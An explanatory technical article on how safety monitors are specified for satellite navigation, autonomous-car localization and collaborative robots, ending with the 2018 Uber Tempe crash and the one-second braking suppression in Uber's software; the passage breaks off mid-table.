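The ground collision system proposed for light aircraft goes into standby when its navigation data become too poor, so it needs a monitor to judge their quality. Satellite navigation has had such a monitor for decades. It matters most when an aircraft follows satellite guidance down through cloud to a runway, because an autopilot with a wrong position will fly a steady approach to the wrong place. If the monitor judges that the position can no longer be trusted, the backup action is a missed approach, in which the pilot stops descending and climbs away. The monitor's designers start from a single requirement that covers missed detections, false alarms and delay, and then calculate how much sensor noise it allows.

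### The four parts of the requirement

- The alert limit is the largest position error that the operation can tolerate.
- The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the error passing that limit and the warning.
- The integrity risk is the probability that the error passes the limit and no warning comes in time.
- The continuity risk is the probability that the service drops out during an operation after working at the start. False alarms are one cause.

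The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the values, and the Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority (SLCAA) reproduces them in *Part 10A Aeronautical Telecommunications Radio Navigational Aids* (2024).

| Operation | Alert limit, horizontal | Alert limit, vertical | Time to alert | Integrity risk | Continuity risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise over an ocean | 7.4 km | None | 5 minutes | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ per hour |
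| Approach with vertical guidance, type I | 40 m | 50 m | 10 seconds | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach | 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds |
| Approach with vertical guidance, type II | 40 m | 20 m | 6 seconds | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach | 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 35 to 10 m | 6 seconds | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach | 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds |

The limits tighten as the aircraft gets closer to things it could hit. At 140 knots on a typical three-degree approach, an aircraft sinks about 23 metres in six seconds. An LPV-200 approach uses the 35-metre vertical limit and brings the aircraft down to 200 feet (61 metres), where the pilot must see the runway or climb away.

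A final approach lasts about 150 seconds, or ten of the 15-second intervals, so the continuity limit allows roughly one interruption in 12,500 approaches. That is 400 times the permitted rate of unannounced errors. The F-16's designers put avoiding false alarms first, but a false alarm here can force a missed approach, a manoeuvre that crews practise and that mostly uses extra time and fuel.

The alert limit still allows a height error of 34 metres, which would be alarming at 61 metres above the ground. ARAIM Technical Subgroup's *WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup Reference Airborne Algorithm Description Document* (2019), a joint European and American design, therefore adds further tests for LPV-200. Height errors must stay within 4 metres 95% of the time, and a fault too small for the monitor to detect reliably may cause an error above 15 metres no more than once in 100,000 times.

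### Checking the satellites against each other

The usual monitor inside the receiver is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver measures its distance, or range, to each satellite from the signal's travel time. It must solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so four satellites give a position but no way to check it. According to Garmin's *What Is RAIM and How Does It Affect Approach Operations?* (2026), the receiver needs a fifth satellite to detect a fault and a sixth to work out which satellite to discard.

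*Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on the method, explains the check with an example in which two instruments measure a single coordinate. Each has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and they read 0 and 10. The best estimate is the average, 5, but the readings differ by far too much for noise to explain. Their difference divided by √2 should have a standard deviation of 1, but its value here is about 7. At least one instrument is faulty, though two readings aren't enough to tell which.

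A real receiver checks its ranges in much the same way. Some versions compute a position from all the satellites, compare each measured range with the range expected at that position, and add up the squared differences (the differences are called residuals). The newer design recomputes the position leaving out each suspect satellite in turn, and raises an alert if the position moves too far.

The permitted false-alarm rate determines the detection threshold. The continuity limit of 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds covers every cause of lost service, and the chapter describes a design that allocates half of it, 4 × 10⁻⁶, to the receiver's own test. A normally distributed statistic with zero mean has that probability of being more than 4.61 standard deviations from zero, so the threshold is set at 4.61 standard deviations. The ARAIM Technical Subgroup considers it adequate to apply the 15-second allowance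 to a whole 150-second approach, because the errors change slowly and the chances of a false alarm in the ten intervals are therefore far from independent.

### Dividing up the risk

The integrity limit determines how many faults the monitor may miss. For each possible fault k, let pₖ be the probability that it is present and βₖ the probability that it causes an excessive error without an alert. Then

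integrity risk = p₁β₁ + p₂β₂ + p₃β₃ + …

Designers start with the total risk they can accept, estimate how often the satellites fail, and then work out the highest miss rate the monitor can have without exceeding that risk.

*M.C. for Am. to CAR ANS Part 6* (2019), another national text of the ICAO standard, sets a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour on the rate at which a GPS satellite may develop a large range error without a prompt alert. If such a fault lasts an hour on average before the satellite's operators deal with it, the chance that a given satellite is faulty at a given moment is 10⁻⁵. With ten satellites in view, the chance that one is faulty is about 10⁻⁴. The ARAIM Technical Subgroup's design allows a total integrity risk of 10⁻⁷ per approach, half ICAO's figure. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻⁴ gives β = 10⁻³, so the monitor may miss 1 fault in 1,000.

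Two satellites might also fail together. Ten satellites form 45 pairs, and if faults are independent, each pair has a 10⁻¹⁰ probability of failing together, for a total of 4.5 × 10⁻⁹. That is less than 5% of the budget, so the designer can leave double faults unmonitored and count them all as missed detections. The reference design does this systematically, adding the most likely faults to its list of monitored faults until the rest have a combined probability below 8 × 10⁻⁸.

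Splitting the risk makes it easier to test. To demonstrate an integrity risk of 10⁻⁷ directly with 95% confidence, engineers would need 30 million approaches without an unannounced error. To demonstrate a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, they need 3,000 simulated faults without a miss, which they can run in an afternoon.

### The protection level

In flight, the receiver must check whether the current satellites and noise levels are good enough to meet that miss rate. It does this by calculating a protection level, a bound on its position error. The true error may exceed this bound without an alert only as often as the integrity budget allows.

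In the two-instrument example, each reading has noise with standard deviation σ, and one instrument may be faulty. The threshold of 4.61 lets the two readings differ by up to 6.52σ without an alert, so their average can lie up to 3.26σ from the healthy reading. Noise also gives the healthy reading a 1 in 1,000 chance of being off by more than 3.09σ in the harmful direction. Adding the two distances gives a protection level of 6.35σ.

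| Case | Noise, σ | Protection level | Against a 35 m alert limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 3 m | 19 m | Available |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 3 m | 20 m | Available |
| Ten times fewer missed faults | 3 m | 21 m | Available |
| Twice the noise | 6 m | 38 m | Unavailable |

When the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the receiver declares the service unavailable, even if its position is accurate to a metre. Noise and badly placed satellites therefore reduce availability, but they reduce safety only if the receiver underestimates their effect. According to Garmin's guidance, a pilot who reaches the start of the final approach without RAIM must fly the missed approach. ICAO's availability figures range from 99% to 99.999%, or from 88 hours to 5 minutes of lost service a year.

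For a full set of satellites, the receiver solves this equation for the protection level, PL:

2Q(PL / σ₀) + Σ pₖ · Q((PL − Tₖ) / σₖ) = integrity budget

Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. σ₀ is the noise in the position computed from all the satellites, σₖ is the noise in the position computed without the satellites suspected in fault k, and Tₖ is the alert threshold for that fault. If the satellites are few or bunched in one part of the sky, leaving one out makes the computed position much noisier, and PL rises. The reference design can sometimes lower PL by using a slightly less accurate position that depends less on the critical satellite.

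The equation holds for the worst possible fault size, so designers need to know how often satellites fail but not how large the faults are. They model ordinary noise with a normal distribution wide enough to cover the real errors, with an allowance for a constant bias. They use a pessimistic version of this distribution to calculate the protection level and a realistic one to set the false-alarm threshold, because a position bound that is too small is more dangerous than an unexpected interruption.

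*Weighted RAIM for APV* (Milner and Ochieng, 2010) notes that international standards do not specify how to compute protection levels, and that the existing methods are approximations. The protection level is not very sensitive to the error budgets. The ARAIM Technical Subgroup's document lists a false-alarm allowance of 5 × 10⁻⁷ in one place and amounts totalling 4 × 10⁻⁶ in another. In the two-instrument example, that eightfold discrepancy changes the protection level by less than 5%, because the tails of a normal distribution fall off steeply.

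### When the fault probabilities are wrong

The method is much more sensitive to the failure rates it assumes. The ARAIM Technical Subgroup's *Milestone 3 Report* (2016) says that existing receivers were designed on the assumption that each satellite fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and that the chance of a whole constellation failing is negligible. No historical evidence supported these assumptions when the industry accepted them.

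The failure rate of individual satellites can be tested. Thirty satellites accumulate 300,000 satellite-hours in about 14 months, enough to support a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour if none of them fails. The same test for a fault that affects a whole constellation would take 34 years, because each hour of operation adds only one constellation-hour.

RAIM is also worst at detecting constellation faults. If several satellites have consistent errors, their ranges can agree perfectly on a false position. *Advanced RAIM* cites two such events in Russia's GLONASS, one of which happened because operators adjusted the clock reference one satellite at a time. If this kind of fault had a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the monitor missed it every time, the resulting risk would be 1,000 times the 10⁻⁷ budget. The remedy is to compare constellations run by different operators, and ICAO's *Proposals for the amendment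 of Annex 10, Volume I* (2021) included adding Europe's Galileo and China's BeiDou to the standard.

Spoofing, in which an attacker transmits false signals, does not fit the calculation because the attacker can make the false ranges agree with one another, and records of past equipment failures do not give the probability of an attack. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* describes jamming and spoofing as a significant concern over the last decade.

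### From runways to lanes

*Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019) applied the aviation method to self-driving cars. The researchers, who worked for Ford, wanted automated driving to be about a hundred times safer than human driving, which would match commercial aviation per mile, and they divided up the risk to meet that target.

| Step | Resulting limit |
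| --- | --- |
| Overall target | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile |
| Assume 1 failure in 100 causes a fatal crash | 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile |
| Give half to the driving system and half to the rest of the vehicle | 10⁻⁸ failures per mile |
| Give localization a tenth of the driving system's share | 10⁻⁹ failures per mile |
| Convert at 10 to 85 miles per hour | About 10⁻⁸ failures per hour |

The alert limits come from road geometry. A US freeway lane is 3.6 metres wide and the largest passenger vehicles are 2.1 metres wide, which leaves 0.75 metres on each side. Curves reduce this to 0.72 metres, and an allowance for heading error reduces it further. The final limits are 0.57 metres sideways and 1.40 metres lengthways on freeways, and 0.29 metres in both directions on local streets. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) repeats the calculation for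 cars with a supervising driver, allows 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, and splits the permitted error equally between the car's position and the map.

Several of these steps are debatable. For example, the assumption that 1 failure in 100 is fatal comes from crashes reported to the police, but most brief lane departures harm nobody and go unreported. If errors are normally distributed, though, this assumption has little effect on how accurate the sensors must be. A safety target of 10⁻⁸ puts the alert limit at 5.73 standard deviations, and a target of 10⁻⁷ puts it at 5.33, so relaxing the target tenfold would let the sensors be only 7% noisier.

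The time to alert and the backup action are harder to carry over to cars. At 70 miles per hour, a heading error of 1.5 degrees, the limit for freeways, moves a car 0.8 metres sideways in a second, so the car would leave its lane long before a six-second warning arrived. A car also has no backup action as safe as an aircraft's option of climbing away. Reid and colleagues conclude that localization must always be available while the car drives itself. An aircraft can easily stay safe when the service is declared unavailable, but a car that loses its position in a tunnel must still respond safely with traffic behind it.

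### Errors without a known distribution

Reid and colleagues did not think any single technology could meet their limits in all conditions. Ford's research cars combined satellite navigation with cameras, radar, inertial sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The main objection to extending the method is that nobody has characterised the errors of cameras and lidar nearly as well as those of satellite range measurements.

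*Integrity of Visual Navigation* (2022), a review of camera-based positioning, finds no agreed framework for monitoring it. The camera can be badly calibrated, its images can be overexposed or blurred by motion, and the software can match a feature in the image to the wrong point on the map. Even with good images and correct matches, the calculation may produce a wrong position. *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* (2021) notes that when a car compares camera images with a lidar-based map, the error depends on the buildings, the visible features and the light, which makes it hard to express as a formula. The paper instead proposes training a neural network to estimate the protection level, but engineers then have to validate the network.

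The probability of very large errors depends heavily on the shape of the error distribution. Reid and colleagues translate their freeway limit of 0.57 metres into a requirement that 95% of sideways errors stay within 0.20 metres. If the errors are normal, about 2 in 100 million then exceed the limit. If they follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off more slowly, about 1 in 5,000 do. A developer who checked only the 95% figure could not tell the two distributions apart. To reduce the probability of exceeding the limit to 10⁻⁸ with Laplace errors, 95% of them would have to stay within about 9 centimetres.

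Research on integrity monitoring for sensors other than satellite navigation is ongoing. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) notes that this work is much more recent than integrity monitoring in aviation, which goes back decades. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), which proposes locating cars in road tunnels with cameras and fibre-optic cables, includes a rule for switching to a degraded mode when the protection level exceeds the alert limit, but leaves how to calculate the protection level as an open requirement. It recommends calling any calculated value only a candidate until tests show how often the true error exceeds it.

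The top-down allocation still works for such sensors, and it shows roughly how much evidence they would need. Suppose a camera system gets its position badly wrong once in 1,000 hours. To meet 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, its monitor could miss at most 1 in 100,000 of these errors, and showing that with 95% confidence would take 300,000 errors with none missed. Collecting that many on the road would take 300 million hours of driving, so most would have to come from simulation or deliberately corrupted recordings.

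## Robots that stop for people

A satellite receiver converts sensor noise into a distance, the protection level, and compares it with a fixed limit. Engineers who design safeguards for factory machines convert both noise and delay into the minimum distance a person must be from the machine when it begins to stop. Here the primary controller is the machine's program, the monitor is a sensor connected to a safety controller, and the backup action is a protective stop. The formulas for this distance contain neither a missed-detection rate nor a false-alarm rate, but the numbers a designer puts into them affect both.

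### Where to put a light curtain

A light curtain is a set of parallel beams across the opening of a machine, which stops when a hand or body interrupts a beam. Engineers have to place the curtain far enough from the moving parts that nobody can reach them before they stop. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the international standard for positioning such sensors, used the rule

S = K · T + C

The minimum distance from the light curtain to the hazard is S = K × T + C, where K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the total time from detection until the hazard stops, and C allows for how far a hand or arm can get past the sensor before it responds. At the standard walking speed of 1,600 millimetres per second, a total time of 300 milliseconds requires a distance of 480 millimetres plus C. Every extra 100 milliseconds of delay adds 160 millimetres, whether it comes from a slow sensor,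 a slow controller or worn brakes.

The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), replaced the 2010 edition that November. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the new rule as S = K · T + D_DS + Z. D_DS is the new name for the reaching allowance, and Z covers effects such as measurement uncertainty and weakening brakes. If the hazard moves, engineers also add the distance it can travel after detection, allowing for any speed it gains before the controller reacts.

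These are meant to be worst-case values, but ISO excludes people who run, jump or fall towards the machine. It defends its approach speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience". Someone running at 4 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres in those 300 milliseconds, two and a half times as far as the walker. The standard therefore allows some missed detections but gives no estimate of how often they happen.

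The stopping time, T, has a similar gap. According to Pilz, engineers who measure it use the highest of ten measurements. If stopping times vary at random, the next stop has a 1 in 11 chance of being slower than all ten, which is a good reason to add a tolerance.

The distance S protects people only if the equipment works, so engineers also set a limit on dangerous failures per hour. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop whose sensing and decision-making parts together fail dangerously about once in 170 million hours. The researchers, who work for Siemens, put a light curtain and a safety controller of this type around a humanoid robot. They could use existing standards to assess everything up to the stop command, but not the robot's response to it. A walking humanoid would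 fall over if its power were cut, so it has to keep balancing while it stops, and nobody has certified the software that does this. Without a certified stopping time, engineers can still calculate S, but they cannot guarantee that it is large enough.

### When the robot moves towards the person

Many robot arms now work without a fence and slow down as people approach. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. ISO published a formula for it in 2016 in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 2025 revision of the main robot standard, ISO 10218, absorbed that specification. The separation distance now has its own mandatory annex in ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of the standard that covers complete robot cells. That document still refers to the 2010 edition of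 ISO 13855, although a new edition of ISO 13855 had come out three months earlier.

Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula from the specification:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The example in the table uses settings from *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests on a UR10e arm. The reaction time T_r is 0.15 seconds, the arm brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, and the person walks at 1.6 metres per second. If the arm is moving towards the person at 1 metre per second, its stopping time T_s is 0.4 seconds.

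| Term | What it covers | Who supplies the numbers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S_h = 1.6 × (T_r + T_s) | How far the person walks before the robot has stopped | The standard, for walking speed; the makers of the sensor, controller and robot, for the times | 0.88 m |
| S_r = v_r × T_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | Makers of the sensor and safety controller | 0.15 m |
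| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | Robot maker, or tests with the real load | 0.20 m |
| C | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | Sensor maker, for the resolution; ISO 13855, for the allowance | 0.25 m for C, Z_d and Z_r together |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | Sensor maker | |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | Robot maker | |

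The person's walking accounts for nearly 60% of the 1.48-metre total. Better brakes therefore help mostly because the person has less time to walk before the arm stops. Slowing the arm to half a metre per second cuts the total to about 0.94 metres.

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives a typical robot position error of 0.1 millimetres, which designers can ignore. The error in the person's position is much larger and comes from sources such as low scanner resolution and imperfect alignment of the scans. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* adds that the reaction times must include the software's longest possible running time and allow for hardware faults. Using an average running time would make the distance too short when the software is slow.

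Whoever assembles the cell has to combine figures from several suppliers, and each figure can become outdated. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring the worst-case reaction and stopping times on the real equipment, and reopening the safety case if a change to the camera, firmware or layout invalidates those measurements. In the UR10e example, if wear reduced the arm's braking from 2.5 to 2 metres per second squared, the required distance would grow from 1.48 to 1.69 metres. An extra 60 milliseconds of delay would add another 0.16 metres. With both changes, a robot that kept its original setting would start braking more than a third of a metre too late.

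The assumed walking speed also makes a large difference to the required distance. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes that people approach at no more than 0.8 metres per second, because the workspace is small. With the paper's other values, and assuming the arm brakes evenly, the required distance is about 0.35 metres, compared with 0.53 metres at the standard walking speed. The shorter distance may be reasonable for someone working at a bench, but it gives less protection if that person lunges for a falling part.

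### How noise and delay enlarge the margin

The same reasoning applies to any machine that needs room to stop. The margin for the car approaching a wall covered only braking and latency, but it must also be larger to allow for sensor errors. Suppose a vehicle travels towards an obstacle at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its monitor has a latency of 0.3 seconds, and its sensors may be wrong by 0.5 metres per second in speed and 1.5 metres in position.

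| Contribution | Distance |
| --- | --- |
| Braking from 10 m/s | 10.0 m |
| Latency of 0.3 s | 3.0 m |
| Speed up to 0.5 m/s higher than measured | 1.2 m |
| Obstacle up to 1.5 m closer than measured | 1.5 m |
| Total | 15.7 m |

The monitor must act at 15.7 metres because it cannot detect whether the errors are at their worst, although they usually aren't. If the driver was about to brake hard at 12 metres, the vehicle would have stopped in time, so the intervention was a false alarm. The same is true whenever the driver would have braked between 15.7 and 10 metres. Covering the worst case causes these nuisance activations, and the terrain buffer in the F-16 has the same effect.

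A designer can also use the breakdown to decide what to improve. Cutting the latency by a tenth of a second saves about 1.05 metres, as much as reducing the position error by that distance. The distance added by latency grows with the vehicle's speed, while the allowance for position error stays the same.

Control theorists express this margin as a smaller safe set. Hobbs and colleagues note that a safety guarantee fails if the real system departs significantly from the model, and suggest using a model that includes the uncertainty. Such a model can be written

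next state = F(x, u, w)

where x is the current state, u is the action, and w is a disturbance that may take any value within a stated bound. A robust safe set is a set of states that the backup action never lets the system leave, whatever disturbance within the bound occurs, and that contains no harmful states. Sensor error shrinks the usable set further, because the monitor knows only a measured state. It may let an action pass only if every state consistent with the measurement lies inside the set. For the vehicle, with measured distance d and measured speed v, the condition is

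d − 1.5 ≥ 0.3 × (v + 0.5) + (v + 0.5)² / 10

At a measured speed of 10 metres per second, this again gives 15.7 metres.

The guarantee holds only when conditions stay within the assumed bounds. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 metres per second squared, the worst case needs 18.4 metres, and a monitor that waits until 15.7 metres may act too late. If the designer changes the bound to include wet roads, the monitor will also intervene earlier on dry roads, unless it can measure how slippery the road is.

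Parma and colleagues built a controller on this principle. It uses a control barrier function, a formula that is positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. Five hundred times a second, the controller predicts the smallest distance between arm and person if the arm braked now, and subtracts a buffer of 0.25 metres. It then chooses movements that keep the result at or above zero. The prediction assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant while the arm brakes, and the buffer is meant to cover the error in that assumption.

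In a test on the real arm, the value became negative when a person moved quickly towards the arm, sometimes while the arm was still moving towards them. A negative value means that the predicted distance was smaller than the buffer, not necessarily that there was a collision. The arm was already slowing down or starting to turn back, but it could not reverse instantly. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger buffer, which would also make the arm slow down or move away more often.

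### How often the monitor must check

A monitor that checks the system at intervals can miss something that happens between checks. In the worst case, danger arises just after a check, so the latency has to include a full interval. For the vehicle, an interval of 0.1 seconds accounts for about a metre of the margin.

Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, ask how short the interval between a monitor's checks must be. They divide situations into four levels of risk, called safer, safe, unsafe and bad. The monitor should switch to the backup controller when the system leaves the safer level, and the system must never reach the bad level. If the interval is too long, the system can pass through one or more levels before the next check.

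Their strictest condition allows at most one change of level between two checks. The system then cannot enter and leave the bad level unnoticed, so it is enough to examine the moments when the monitor checks. This condition is hard to prove, so they also define a weaker one, which allows the system to move into a neighbouring level and back between checks but not to skip a level. They use an automated solver to look for a proof that covers every speed and acceleration in a scenario. If they also prove that the backup controller can reduce the risk within one period, either condition guarantees that the system returns to the safer level within a fixed time.

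In one scenario, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at up to 10 metres per second. It can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brake at 8. At top speed, its distance to the crossing shrinks by 10 metres every second. If it is also accelerating, its stopping distance grows by 2.5 metres per second, so the gap between the two distances shrinks by 12.5 metres per second. A monitor that checks ten times a second must therefore use risk levels at least 1.25 metres wide, or the car can skip a level between checks.

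Wider levels can also make up for bad readings. In a second scenario, where one car follows another, Nigam and Talcott space the levels so that each covers one checking interval of reaction time. A car at the safer level can get two wrong risk readings in a row before it gets too close, and a car at the safe level can get one. A designer can use this slack to wait for a second reading before braking, which removes many false alarms caused by momentary noise. Waiting does not help against an error that persists for several checks.

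Checking more often reduces the delay but requires faster computation. The controller for the UR10e has 2 milliseconds to find each new command, and it failed in 0.0004% of cycles. At 500 cycles a second, that is about one failure every eight minutes. After a failure, the controller repeats the previous command, and a walking person covers about 3 millimetres before the next attempt. An isolated failure is therefore harmless, though a long run of them would not be.

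### Worst-case bounds and probabilities

Adding up the worst cases assumes that every error reaches its maximum in the dangerous direction at the same time. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) describes a probabilistic alternative. For each possible action, the system predicts a distribution of the smallest safety margin that might result and checks a low quantile of it. If the 1% quantile is above zero, the predicted chance of breaching the margin is below 1%.

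In the vehicle example, suppose the errors in speed and position are independent and normally distributed, and that each stated error is three standard deviations. Braking and latency still take up 13 metres. The combined effect of the two errors has a standard deviation of about 0.63 metres, so an allowance of three standard deviations adds 1.9 metres instead of 2.7. The monitor can then delay braking until 14.9 metres, with a 0.13% chance that this is too late. Under the same assumptions, the 15.7-metre rule is too late about once in 90,000 times.

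The saving of 0.8 metres depends on the errors being independent. If one badly calibrated camera causes both errors, they reach their extremes together and almost all of the saving disappears. Normal distributions can also badly underestimate how often large errors occur, which is a serious problem for camera-based positioning of cars. A worst-case bound requires only a limit that the error never exceeds, not a distribution.

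People's movements are harder to describe with either a fixed maximum speed or a probabilistic forecast. Someone may walk faster than the assumed maximum, and a forecast based on recordings of workers may fail for a visitor who trips. For a person near a heavy robot arm, assuming a fixed walking speed seems safer because an inspector can check it without trusting a forecast. A probabilistic forecast is easier to defend where a second layer of protection, such as a limit on contact force, makes its failures less serious.

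### What the distance costs in production

Large separation distances reduce output. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, cite a survey of German companies that install robots in which 75% said safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots. They also cite an experiment by Scalera and colleagues, whose controller continuously resized the safety zones around the robot arm. The controller cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with fixed zones and by up to 26.5% compared with a similar method that also adjusts the zones.

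Parma and colleagues report an even larger difference. In a 15,000-second simulation that used the same recorded human movements for every controller, the standard worst-case rule let the arm complete 41 laps of its task. Their controller completed 789 laps but reached only 93% of the intended points, because it lets the arm leave its path slightly to avoid the person. A version that didn't limit these detours completed 994 laps and reached 63% of the points.

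The comparison probably exaggerates how much the standard rule reduces the arm's output. The arm ran at 15% of its intended pace under that rule and at 81% with the new controller. That difference in pace would explain about five times as many laps, but the reported figure is 19 times as many. The new controller could also steer the arm around the person, while the standard rule could only slow it along its path. Some of the gain therefore comes from this more flexible backup action rather than from the less cautious prediction.

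Bajrami and colleagues studied two working factory cells, where a laser scanner stops the robot if anyone enters a fixed protective field. A larger field lets the robot move faster because it has more room to stop, but it also causes more false alarms, which are stops triggered by passers-by. Shrinking the field reduces these false alarms, but the robot must then move more slowly or brake harder. With the UR10e settings above, for example, reducing the field from 1.744 to 1.435 metres would lower the permitted speed from about 1.2 to 0.96 metres per second.

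To find the best size, they recorded people's movements with a camera over several shifts and replayed the recordings against each permitted field. They then chose the field with the smallest

c_s × λ + c_p × (1 − v / v_nom)

λ is the rate of protective stops, v is the speed the field allows and v_nom is the robot's normal speed. The costs c_s and c_p convert stops and slow running into lost production time. The formula has no cost for a missed detection, because every field in the comparison already satisfies the separation rule. The designers thus settle safety first and then look for the least disruptive of the remaining options.

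In one cell, the method reduced the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells, though Bajrami and colleagues call their figures indicative because the sample is small. The camera provides information to a safety engineer and does not control the robot. If its data on where people walk are wrong, the factory may choose a less productive field, but the laser scanner protects people as before.

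Himmelsbach and colleagues propose using thermal cameras to remove a different source of false alarms. Ordinary scanners cannot tell a self-driving cart from a person, so the robot slows down for both. The thermal cameras could tell them apart and detect a person up to 4 metres away, so the robot could let carts come closer. The thermal camera then becomes part of the safety system, because mistaking a person for a cart would cause a missed detection. This mistake is a real possibility because clothing, helmets and masks weaken the heat signal.

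Factories may be slow to adopt any of these methods. Bajrami and colleagues found only two companies willing to test theirs. Companies worried about data protection, and changing an approved safety field means repeating the risk assessment. In the German survey, only 32% of respondents thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell already in operation. Bajrami and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the field while the cell is being planned, but their method needs recordings from a cell in use.

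## The 2018 Tempe crash and the one-second suppression of braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's developers had added a one-second delay before braking because they worried that false alarms would make the cars brake hard for no reason. Designers of factory safeguards account for even a tenth of a second of delay by increasing the distance people must keep from the machine.

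In the Tempe crash, the primary controller was Uber's driving software, and the monitor was the part of that software that judged whether a collision was imminent. Uber relied mainly on a human operator in the driver's seat to take the backup action.

### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records of its speed and of how its software interpreted the sensor data.

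| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Radar detects her; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two predictions above |
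| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible; the one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The wait ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
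| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and past positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated Herzberg as a new object. Without a history, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough to accumulate a history, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It did not account for the possibility that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, and in any case it never classified her as a pedestrian.

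The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before it. She braked 0.7 seconds after the collision. The car slowed slightly before impact, mostly because its planned route turned right at the next junction.

### The rules for an emergency

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes what happened next:

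1. For one second, the software held back any braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression.
2. If braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked.
3. If it could not, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

The operator could take over at any point, but no alert told her that the wait had begun.

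These rules left the software almost no chance to handle a real emergency by itself. At 43 miles per hour, a car braking within both limits needs about 40 metres to stop, so a stationary obstacle counts as an emergency only if it is closer than that. The car covers about 19 metres during the wait, leaving at most about 20 metres. It needs 21 metres to stop even at 0.92 g, the deceleration Tempe police estimated it could achieve on that road. At that speed, the software could therefore brake hard after the wait only if the danger had eased in the meantime, for example because the obstacle had moved.

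Uber also switched off a second monitor, the Volvo XC90's own emergency braking, whenever Uber's software was driving. This removed a safeguard that did not depend on how Uber's software classified objects. Uber and Volvo said that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

### What one second cost

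The car travelled about 19 metres during the wait, going from about 22 metres away from Herzberg to less than 4. Braking immediately at 0.92 g could in theory have stopped it just in time, if the brakes had taken effect almost instantly. At Uber's limit of 0.71 g, the car would have needed about 27 metres to stop, so the software could not have prevented the collision, but it could have made the impact much slower.

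The following rough estimates assume that braking never exceeds 0.71 g and that the car was already slowing gently for its turn. The third column gives the largest permitted increase in braking each second. Uber raised this limit from 5 to 20 after the crash.

| Wait | Hard braking to reduce an impact | Limit on build-up (m/s² each second) | Speed at impact |
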